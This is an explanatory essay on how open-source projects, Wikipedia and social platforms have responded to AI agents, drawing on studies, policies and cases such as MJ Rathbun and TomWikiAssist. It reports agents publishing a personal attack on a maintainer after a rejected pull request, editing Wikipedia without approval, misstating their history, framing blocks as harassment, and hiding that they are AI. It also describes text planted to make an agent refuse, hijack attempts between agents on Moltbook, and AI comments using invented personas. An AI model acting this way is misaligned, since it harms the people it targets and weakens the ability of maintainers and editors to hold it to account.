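Popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study that found the same gap between pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and those the same people wrote themselves for the same projects. This comparison is more convincing because it rules out the possibility that agents have less skilled users. Other researchers read a sample of rejected pull requests by hand and found that most were duplicates, had failed automated tests, or had reviewers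 who never finished reviewing them.

Projects that have usually rejected agents' contributions tend to reject new ones too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster, which was also the aim of MJ Rathbun's change. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. In one group of reluctant projects, maintainers rejected 94% of the changes from accounts with no tie to the project.

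Among the projects most welcoming to agents, maintainers accepted 96% of the fixes written by OpenAI's Codex. But 97% of those went in without third-party review, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the code was good.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects also merge agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discuss them less. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine its work in 40.1% of cases, while the equivalent figure for human requests was 21.5%. The share of merged agent requests that no human reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the human rate. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of these results reverse if researchers make different but equally reasonable choices, such as whether to count the developer who started the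 agent as an independent reviewer.

The studies measure how long a request stayed open, which can include hours when nobody was reading it, and not how much effort the review took. Fast decisions therefore don't show that review is easy. Many of the requests also come from developers who use an agent on their own project, where a bad request wastes only their own time. The 94% rejection rate is probably a better guide to how projects treat uninvited requests from a stranger's agent.

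### Bans, and the doubts behind them

Most written policies in open source allow AI contributions, although press coverage of angry maintainers suggests that open source is turning against AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. In an earlier and smaller sample, 78% were permissive. The increase may only reflect the different sample, but it gives no sign of a move towards bans.

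In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, adopted one of the earliest bans on contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A month later NetBSD, another operating system, declared that it would presume AI-generated code to be "tainted", so nobody may add it without written approval from its core team.

QEMU, a program that simulates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-generated code in June 2025. Its contributors have to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for AI-generated code while the copyright status of AI output was unsettled. *To Ban or not to Ban?* was still citing QEMU's rule in March 2026. Codeberg, a competitor of GitHub, has since changed its terms of service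 to ban AI-generated contributions across the whole site, according to Raskin and colleagues.

The copyright argument applies to all AI code, even good code that a human has carefully checked. The complaint about wasted time applies only to bad or unchecked code, and most projects have written their rules to deal with that.

### A human who understands the change

About two-thirds of the policies in the study by Hora and colleagues require a person to review, understand or test AI-assisted work, and 43.4% make the human contributor accountable for it. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, adopted such a rule in January 2026. Contributors may use any tool, but a human has to read the output before asking anyone else to review it.

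Matplotlib's policy in February 2026 was similar. Golin (2026) copied it into an email proposing that NuttX, an operating system for small devices, adopt the same text. Contributors who used AI had to understand their changes and be able to explain why they were right. The policy strictly forbade using bots or agents to post AI-generated content to pull requests. MJ Rathbun therefore broke the rule by opening its pull request, whatever the quality of its code.

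By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* described acceptable AI use in more detail. Contributors could use AI to understand existing code, get ideas, and translate or proofread their comments. They could not use it to solve problems they could not have solved themselves, and they still could not let an agent deal with the project directly. The pull request form also had a section where contributors could state whether and how they had used AI.

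Just under half of the policies that Hora and colleagues collected require such a disclosure, but projects disagree about what it should include and where it should go. Fedora, another version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that asks contributors to disclose AI help when a significant part of the work comes unchanged from a tool. In its documentation, the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, asks developers to name the tool on a line beginning "Assisted-by". It also tells agents not to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, because only a human can certify it. Some other projects forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that certain coding agents add by default. A person who sends code to several projects can easily break one project's rule while following another's.

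### Vouching, closing the door and ending bounties

Some projects restrict who may contribute instead of how contributors write their code. Ghostty, a terminal program, has moved to an invitation-only model. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, built a system called Vouch, which requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for newcomers before they can take part. Vouch serves some of the same purposes as an agent ID, but it relies on acquaintances instead of a company that checks passports. Like a personhood credential, it can't show who uses the account after approval.

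The drawing-software company tldraw stopped accepting outside code. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, told LeadDev that the pull requests looked good on the surface but had clearly come from people who had asked an AI tool to fix the problem. GitHub had no setting to block these pull requests at the time, so he wrote a script that closed every pull request from outside the company.

The curl project, which maintains a file-transfer tool, used to pay people who reported security flaws. AI-written reports multiplied, and each took hours to check, so curl ended the payments in January 2026. The web framework Fastify also shut down its programme on HackerOne, a site that manages such reports, when it could no longer cope with the number it received. Ending payments removes a reason to send unchecked reports, without anyone having to work out which ones an AI wrote. But it also gives skilled people less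 reason to look for real flaws, and it wouldn't deter someone who runs an agent as an experiment.

These policies are very new. Of 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of them.

### Why beginners get the easy issues

MJ Rathbun's pull request answered an issue that matplotlib had labelled "good first issue". Matplotlib's guide describes such issues as well-documented tasks that aren't urgent and don't require a deep understanding of the code. The project hopes that people who complete one will stay and take on harder work, so it closes AI-generated pull requests for these issues.

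This explains why Shambaugh spent longer writing the issue about the speed-up than he would have needed to make the change himself. The extra time made sense as an investment in a future contributor, and he wrote that such effort is "wasted on ephemeral AI agents". The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, a library for analysing X-ray data, also bars AI from easy issues because their value is "for a human to learn by doing".

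Reserving issues for newcomers may work less well than its supporters hope. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) cites earlier research that found newcomers don't resolve many of the issues reserved for them. A project could reasonably let agents try issues left untouched for a year, but the maintainers would have to decide that. Matplotlib's issue was recent enough that a beginner might still have taken it.

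### What GitHub has added

GitHub gave maintainers several new controls in 2026. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) covers those from February and June, and GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced another in August. In the table, a collaborator is someone the maintainers allow to change the project directly.

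| Added | What maintainers can do | Would it have stopped MJ Rathbun's pull request? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Turn off pull requests, or accept them only from collaborators | Yes, along with every newcomer's |
| June | Limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once | No, because it needed only one |
| June | Let only collaborators open issues | No, because it answered an existing issue |
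| August | Apply the pull request limit to all of an organisation's projects | No |

Some users welcome the limits. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an agent project, told GitHub, "It's helped us want to review pull requests again." Vincent Koc of OpenClaw said his project gets so many pull requests that it had to build bots to fight spam. GitHub chose these quotations to promote the feature, so they aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that the makers of agents need protection too.

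The limit applies to each project separately, so it doesn't stop an account from sending one pull request to each of hundreds of projects. GitHub wrote in June that it was exploring ways to catch this. Drafts don't count towards the limit, and a developer quoted by Visual Studio Magazine pointed out that people could use them to get around it. Maintainers also have to keep their own lists of trusted contributors, though GitHub plans to exempt some people automatically, for example if the project has already merged their work. GitHub has also considered letting projects require each pull request to refer to an existing issue, but MJ Rathbun's pull request did refer to one, so this rule wouldn't have blocked it.

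None of the new controls lets a maintainer identify an agent's operator. GitHub counts an agent's pull requests towards its user's limit, but an operator who gives each agent its own account, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, gets a new limit with each account.

### Do people follow the rules?

Contributors seldom disclose AI use, even when a project asks. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) searched the public records of eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask for disclosure on their pull request forms. In the median project, 4.56% of the pull requests opened in 2026 included a disclosure. Among 11 quantum-computing projects, only three of which ask for disclosure, the median was 0.43%.

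Asking may therefore help a little, although the two groups could differ in other ways. Nobody knows how many of the contributors had used AI, so the study can't measure how many didn't disclose it. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 30% of projects on GitHub had adopted coding agents by early 2026. A project can adopt an agent and still write most of its code by hand, but the difference between 30% and 4.56% is large enough to suggest that a lot of AI use goes undisclosed. In one project, half of the year's commits (saved changes) included a disclosure, but one conscientious maintainer had made nearly all of those.

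In Raskin and colleagues' sample, contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of the requests that maintainers marked as slop, including about 1% where they did so only after a maintainer asked. Some of the other contributors may not have used AI. Maintainers usually gave no reason for their decision, and some who did wrote only that a request "looks AI to me".

How often people evade a ban on AI contributions is even harder to measure, because a project can list the AI-written requests it catches but not the ones it unknowingly merges. One small project's *How to contribute* page forbids AI at every step but acknowledges that "This system works based on trust." The threat of being banned from a project may still deter people who care about their reputation there, but it does little to deter an operator who can open another account.

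MJ Rathbun either never read matplotlib's policy or disregarded it, rather than trying to evade it. Larson (2026) pointed out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the project had published clear rules and that, judging by the agent's website, the attack came within four days of its deployment. One easy improvement would be to put the rules in AGENTS.md or a similar file, which many coding agents read before they start work. Hora and colleagues found AI policies for contributors in such files in only 34 of the 2,000 projects.

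### What happens to honest newcomers

Rules that keep out strangers' agents also make it harder for some new people to contribute. GitHub concedes that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, so it left the restrictions optional. One developer called the February settings "anti-OSS" (open-source software) and wanted GitHub to detect agents and let projects block only those. That would be fairer if detection were reliable, but an agent that uses an ordinary account and the usual command-line tool looks much like a human programmer.

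The best available evidence on newcomers comes from an analysis of 294 projects that Raskin and colleagues describe. In 2025, projects received more pull requests but merged a smaller share of them, and that share fell further for people who contributed only once. Maintainers had probably become more suspicious of strangers, and strangers were probably sending worse code, but the data can't separate the two effects. Nobody appears to have counted the people who gave up before sending anything.

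Suspicion can also fall unfairly on people who write in a second language, since their polished English may come from a translation program. Matplotlib explicitly allows translation and proofreading, and asks people to stay close to their original wording. It also offers newcomers a monthly meeting and a chat room where they can ask for help or an informal review before submitting anything. These take up volunteers' time, but a person who has talked to the maintainers is much less likely to look like a bot.

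Some policies recommend harsher treatment. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures against slop, of which nearly half involved closing pull requests aggressively and about a fifth involved banning or blocking users. A few projects publicly denounce offenders. A maintainer who does that without firm evidence risks publicly accusing an honest beginner of something they didn't do, which is close to what the agent did to Shambaugh.

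### Matplotlib's answer to the agent

After the agent linked to its attack, another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, explained in the thread why the project reserves some issues for newcomers. Shambaugh then wrote a long reply, addressed partly to the agent and partly to whoever was running it.

He told the agent that a public post accusing a maintainer of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed pull request, whether or not a written policy forbade it. He said it should have left a comment asking for an explanation instead. He wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he wanted to hold off and see how this unprecedented situation developed. He also asked agents to stop lobbying the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among themselves.

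Shambaugh held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct, as he also did on his blog. Nobody had yet claimed the agent.

His restraint looks sensible in hindsight. A ban would have kept the agent out of matplotlib's threads but not stopped it from blogging, and it would have given the agent another grievance to write about. According to Mossdorf's *WTF*, the agent published an apology the next day titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". The agent admitted that it had "crossed a line" and promised to read projects' guidelines more carefully and to discuss the work instead of the people, but it did not remove the attack. Shambaugh's politeness may have produced the apology, since a language model tends to match the tone of what it reads. The operator's advice to act more professionally may also have contributed.

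Outsiders then made the thread unmanageable. The dispute went viral, and the maintainers locked the discussion, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. Only people with special access to the project can comment on a locked thread, so the lock kept both the agent and the spectators from posting there.

One reader of Shambaugh's second post suggested a more aggressive defence: maintainers could tell an agent that they can't merge its code until it sends them bitcoin, emails its owner or switches itself off. The email would have been useful here. The other two demands are bad ideas because they mean taking a stranger's money or interfering with their computer. An agent that follows a maintainer's joke instructions would also follow someone else's instructions to attack the maintainer.

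### Other agents that pressed or deceived maintainers

Agents were bothering open-source developers before MJ Rathbun. In December 2025, agents in a public experiment called AI Village sent prominent developers unsolicited "acts of kindness". Willison thought these wasted the developers' time but were much less serious than an attack on someone's reputation.

Other agents have been less open about what they were. In February 2026 the security company Socket described an agent that had got code into several well-known projects from a GitHub profile that didn't mention AI. It had also emailed a maintainer to offer its services. Later that month an account calling itself an autonomous security agent sent large projects pull requests designed to make the projects' automated checks run its commands. In May, uploads by OpenAI's agents led RubyGems to stop accepting new users for four days.

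These cases call for different defences. Reading the code before the automated checks run would expose the hostile pull requests, but not an undisclosed agent whose code is fine. Some maintainers might welcome such code, but others worry about what a contributor will do after gaining their trust. In the XZ Utils affair, discovered in 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on a widely used compression tool and then hid a backdoor in it. Agents could let one person build dozens of such identities at once.

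*openclaw is spam like any other automated email* (2026) proposes treating automated comments, pull requests and reviews as spam unless the project's owners set them up. People could still use AI to check their English, but a human would always have to send the message and take responsibility for its words. Maintainers could then block a sender without judging whether the message is kind, useful or hostile. Like a ban, though, the rule depends on maintainers being able to tell that no human sent the message.

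### Should maintainers judge only the code?

Some people agree with MJ Rathbun's demand to "judge the code, not the coder." The reader who called such agents victims thought the maintainers could have avoided the drama by rejecting the change on performance grounds, without mentioning who submitted it. The reader also found it contradictory to reserve an issue for beginners when the project wouldn't have merged the solution anyway.

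The maintainers hadn't yet decided against the speed-up when Shambaugh wrote the issue. A beginner could have spent an evening on it before they decided they didn't want it, though another reader replied that the beginner would at least have got feedback to learn from.

A bigger problem with the proposal to reject the code on its merits is that someone has to spend time assessing them. MJ Rathbun's change was tiny and came with measurements, but the maintainers still needed further discussion to conclude that the gain was too fragile. If every agent were entitled to that much attention, whoever ran the most agents would get the most volunteer time. In his reply to the agent, Shambaugh listed review burden, trust, communication and community health alongside speed as things matplotlib has to consider.

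Matplotlib's February policy also weakens the accusation of prejudice. Except on beginner issues, it let people submit AI-assisted code if they understood it and could explain it. MJ Rathbun's operator could have chosen another issue, read the agent's work and submitted it themselves. Instead, the operator had set up the agent to contribute without human involvement, which the policy did not allow.

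A contributor named Jehudi raised a more careful objection on the NuttX mailing list in February, when Golin proposed adopting matplotlib's policy. Jehudi thought the paragraph on bots was too strict. He gave the example of people who write the code themselves and use AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English isn't their first language, and he considered automatic submission the "next natural step". He wanted the policy to warn that bots can produce low-value work and to punish only those who post it. Golin replied that the policy already allowed people to get help with their English, but that he would not support letting an agent create and submit a pull request without human involvement.

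Jehudi's version would treat a careful operator more fairly, but maintainers would have to read each automated request to decide whether it broke the rule, which is the work they are trying to avoid. That work might be acceptable for a project with plenty of reviewers and good automated tests, but probably not for one with three tired volunteers.

The experience of curl suggests that having somebody check the work matters most. In 2025, while the project was receiving many fake reports, its founder Daniel Stenberg publicly thanked a researcher who had used AI tools to find a long list of real bugs, dozens of which curl fixed. The researcher had reported them under his own name, so curl's developers knew whom to ask about them.

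Shambaugh told the agent that matplotlib's policies would adapt as AI became more capable and reliable. Better models should weaken the complaint about bad code, and might eventually make review much less work. They would do less to weaken the case for reserving beginner issues for people, because matplotlib will still need people who understand it well enough to decide what goes in.

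## How Wikipedia and social platforms have handled agents

Wikipedia also relies on volunteers to check the work of strangers, but programs have edited it almost from the beginning. In 2002 a bot called rambot turned American census data into short articles about towns. Other bots have since removed vandalism and fixed links. Wikipedia's editors therefore had rules about who is responsible for a program's edits long before anyone connected a language model to an account.

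### Approval first, and an operator who answers

As of May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy makes the operator responsible for everything a bot does, including repairing any damage. The operator creates a separate account whose name shows that it is automated, and identifies their own account on the bot's user page. They then apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, which usually allows a short supervised trial before deciding. Approval covers only the task described, and any administrator can block an unapproved bot.

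Wikipedia's bot policy bars unsupervised bots from most changes that call for human judgement. Even spelling corrections fall under this rule, because a program can't be written to handle every case where an odd spelling is right. Writing whole articles goes far beyond what the policy allows. Operators are also supposed to answer messages about their bots themselves, so an operator who told a bot "you respond, dont ask me" would have broken Wikipedia's rules.

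The policy asks for the operator's Wikipedia account but not their legal name, and many editors use pseudonyms. The account is enough for other editors to question or ban the operator, but someone who wanted to sue would still need a court to identify the operator. Applicants should also be editors in good standing, so they have a reputation on the site to lose.

### TomWikiAssist

An account called TomWikiAssist started editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 without applying for approval. It worked on articles about AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. The Wikipedian newsletter's detailed account, *TomWikiAssist*, describes one of the new articles as good enough to pass a casual review but not an expert's. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

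The agent, which called itself Tom and ran on Anthropic's Claude, then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI. In *Being Flagged* (2026), a blog post dated 7 March, it admitted that it should have done so from the start. It said that it checked its citations against databases, and that its mistakes were things like wrong years, not invented sources.

One editor responded to the disclosure by posting text meant to make Claude refuse to continue, and the agent stopped posting. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

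Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked the agent on its talk page what it had been for. It answered at length and gave its operator's full name, which nobody had requested, according to The Wikipedian. Lebleu also asked whether the operator, Bryan, had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to by itself. The agent replied that Bryan had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live. Another editor asked it to identify Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which it declined to do. The same editor also tried again to make the model refuse.

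The agent then posted a list of "Conduct concerns". It complained that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and described the attempt to stop it as harassment. It also claimed that asking for its operator's identity amounted to an attack on a private individual. Because the block kept it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the talk page.

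The complaint about identity was weak, because the agent had already published the name and the bot policy requires an identifiable operator. But the editor had asked for more than the policy requires. Wikipedia strictly forbids editors from revealing each other's real identities, and it was unclear whether an agent could waive that protection for its operator. The agent might also have made up the name, and editors looking for Bryan on LinkedIn could then have found the wrong man.

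On 12 March the agent published *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The post names the editors by username, calls the block "fair" and objects to what followed. It omits the agent's own conduct complaint. It is milder than MJ Rathbun's attack, and most of its claims are about messages that readers could look up on the talk page. However, the agent's blog is unreliable about the agent's history. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes the blog as claiming that the agent had edited "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, when the account was only days old.

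### What changed because the operator had a name

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. He had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Jacobs told 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important subjects and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to attempts to stop the agent and to find out who ran it.

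He also said that he "might have suggested" the agent write about the experience. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes the results in its headline as "angry blogs", but the anger may have started with his suggestion. *Critical Point of View*, a collection of essays edited by Geert Lovink and Nathaniel Tkacz, describes an old Wikipedia precedent, in which an editor called Tawker put his bot forward in an election. When other editors objected, he jokingly had the bot protest, "Bots are editors too!", and everyone knew he had written it.

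Identifying Jacobs as Tom's operator mattered mainly because journalists could then question him. His remark made Tom look less independent than its blog did. MJ Rathbun's operator gave one anonymous statement, and nobody could follow it up in public. If Tom had falsely accused an editor of a crime, that editor could have sued Jacobs without months of subpoenas to identify him. The remark would also have helped show that Jacobs authorised the posts, though not that he knew what they would say.

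The two cases also had similarities. Neither operator read the agent's work before it was published. Jacobs's "might have" is about as hard to check as the other operator's denials. Lebleu had blocked the account before the agent gave a name, just as matplotlib's maintainers could close a pull request without a name. Wikipedia's editors had no power over a blog on GitHub, whoever owned it.

The name also came out by luck. According to ForkLog, Lebleu considers Tom's openness fortunate because other agents have an incentive to hide what they are. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings, and connected through home internet addresses that disguised its origin. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it.

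### Was it fair to make the model refuse?

Wikipedia's bot policy partly supports the editor who tried to stop Tom, because it recommends that operators give other people a way to switch a bot off. As far as the editors knew, Jacobs had provided none, and they didn't know who he was at the time of the first attempt. The text left Jacobs's files and accounts alone, so it was milder than the tricks one of Shambaugh's readers had proposed.

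But an administrator could block the account in moments, and soon did, so the first attempt was a stopgap at best. The second is harder to defend because the agent could by then write only on its own talk page, where Lebleu was asking it questions. If the attempt had worked, it would have cut off the best available source on who was responsible. Text like this can also interfere with other people's AI tools when they read the same page.

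The trick may not keep working, either. The editor whom the agent accused searched its code history on GitHub and, according to The Wikipedian, found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. Using such a trick seems fair in an emergency, when an agent is doing damage and nobody can block it, but Tom's case was not an emergency. Still, the agent's charge of harassment doesn't hold up, because Jacobs was the only person whose interests were at stake, and he had no right to run an unapproved bot.

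### The rule of 20 March 2026

Tom was blocked about two weeks before Wikipedia banned AI-written text, though some coverage implies that the block was for breaking that ban. The rule in force at the time was a guideline of 24 November 2025, which said that editors should not use language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Editors had also adopted a procedure for quickly deleting some AI-generated articles, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

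The guideline adopted on 20 March 2026 prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, whether the article is new or old. There are two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for improvements to their own writing and accept some of them after checking, as long as the model adds no content.
- They may use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough to check the result.

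Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support among more than 40 editors, which is consistent with that count. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, reports the decision without a count. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes, so the exact tally matters less than it would in an ordinary vote. The rule binds only the English-language edition.

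Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An agent's edits now break the rule even if every citation is sound, so volunteers can remove Tom's work without first checking its claim that its sources were real. Like matplotlib's rule, this one also excludes some good work, and Wikipedia will lose some accurate articles.

Enforcement still depends on noticing the agent. Since December 2025, Wikipedia has used filters to detect edits that may contain AI-generated text. Since September 2026, its visual editor has also warned people who paste in text with traces of a chatbot. An agent that submits its edits through software would not get this warning because it would not open that editor. One participant in a discussion of agents pointed out that it makes no practical difference whether an account is an agent or a human pretending to be one.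 That is true for Wikipedia, which would block the account either way, but a court would need to know which it was to assess fault.

### Accusations inside the encyclopedia

Wikipedia has dealt with false stories about living people since long before AI. In May 2005 an anonymous editor wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. The claim stayed up for about four months. A critic of Wikipedia traced the editor's internet address to a delivery company in Nashville, and the man responsible then confessed and apologised. Seigenthaler did not sue.

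Wikipedia's policy on living people requires editors to immediately remove contentious claims that lack a good source, without waiting for discussion. If an agent wrote on Wikipedia that a maintainer had faked benchmarks, it would face much stricter rules than on GitHub. Any reader could delete the sentence without deciding whether it was true, and the agent would have to produce a reliable source to put it back. Blogs have no such rule, which is one reason an agent can do more harm to a person there than on Wikipedia.

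### Labels and verification on social platforms

Most social platforms let people run automated accounts and rely on the operator to declare them. X's developer policy requires bots that post through its programming interface to make clear what they are and who is responsible for them. X also offers a label that links a bot to a human-run account. X's approach resembles Wikipedia's but has no approval stage, and the linked account can use a false name. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, lets bot operators mark their accounts as automated. Meta's labelling rules focus on realistic AI images, video and audio, so they do little about an agent's written accusations.

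Reddit has gone further towards verification. In March 2026 it announced that it would label permitted automated accounts and ask accounts that behave suspiciously to confirm that a human is behind them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that there was a person, not to find out who they were. The check therefore has much the same uses and limits as a personhood credential.

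A verification mark can mislead people if the platform checks very little. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue check mark without X meaningfully verifying who they were.

X reported suspending about 464 million accounts for spam and manipulation in the first half of 2024. Facebook removed about a billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, and Reddit put its removals at around 100,000 accounts a day when it announced the new checks. These totals mostly reflect bulk spam, which platforms can recognise by its volume and often stop at sign-up. They don't separate AI agents from other fake accounts, and they give little idea of how a platform would treat an agent that publishes a single well-written attack.

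### The Zurich experiment

Reddit learned in 2025 how easily AI-written comments could pass for human ones. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested how well AI could persuade people on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In one version, a model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past comments, and another model used those guesses to tailor its argument.

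The comments also used invented life stories. One account posed as a rape survivor, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers reported in a draft that the tailored comments changed the poster's mind about 18% of the time, roughly six times the rate for ordinary users.

The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's systems had caught 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, and the moderators learned about the rest from the researchers. The moderators informed the forum in April 2025 and complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but at first declined to prevent publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then abandoned publication.

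The researchers never gave their names publicly, but the moderators could still get a response because a university was behind the accounts, and it had an ethics commission and a reputation. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator had no such institution behind them.

The researchers said they had read every comment before it went up, which neither Jacobs nor MJ Rathbun's operator did, but they still approved the false life stories. Human review makes it much easier to show that somebody knew what a post contained, but it prevents harm only if the reviewer is willing to reject posts.

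### Moltbook, where the bots might be people

Moltbook reverses the usual rule by admitting agents and letting humans only read. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and within 72 hours it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site didn't limit sign-ups.

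Moltbook asked owners to verify their agents through an account on X, but it had no comparable way to check that an agent had written a post by itself. Shambaugh cited the Tsinghua estimate that humans were behind 54% of the activity. Willison also suspected that some people were telling their bots what to post. The site's software was meant to activate agents about every four hours, but a study found no reliable four-hour pattern in posting times. This is consistent with people prompting their agents by hand, though some owners may have changed the schedule.

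Some of the content on Moltbook was hostile. One team classified 93% of posts about technology as safe, but only 40% of those about politics. Another found 506 attempts to hijack other agents with planted instructions. Tom posted there to warn other agents about the editor's attempt to stop it, and one replied with sympathetic advice. The exchange is poor evidence of how agents behave without human direction, because Jacobs might have suggested the post and a person might have written or prompted the reply. Meta has since bought the site.

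### How many cases are there?

The attack on Shambaugh appears to be the only well-documented case so far of an agent publishing a personal attack on a named person without clear orders to do so. Tom's posts about Wikipedia's editors are a borderline second case, because they used pseudonyms, were fairly restrained, and may have been Jacobs's idea. The other agents that bothered maintainers in 2026 wasted their time or deceived them, but did not publish attacks on them.

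Some people have deliberately used AI to harass others. In early 2025 a Massachusetts man, James Florence, agreed to plead guilty to stalking a university professor for years. His stalking included setting up chatbots that impersonated her and gave strangers her home address. Once investigators had found him, there was little doubt that he had intended the harm.

J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anybody was collecting them (Matias, 2026). He posted this on 14 November 2026, nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, which was the only example he linked to. He expected both deliberate and unintentional cases to become more common.

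The small number of known cases may mean that such attacks are rare, or that others go unrecognized. Shambaugh's case became known because the agent declared itself, its activity was public, and Shambaugh had the skill to investigate and a blog to publish the results. A target without those advantages might see only a nasty article by a stranger and, if the agent behaved like HermeneuticMind, would have no reason to report it as the work of an AI.
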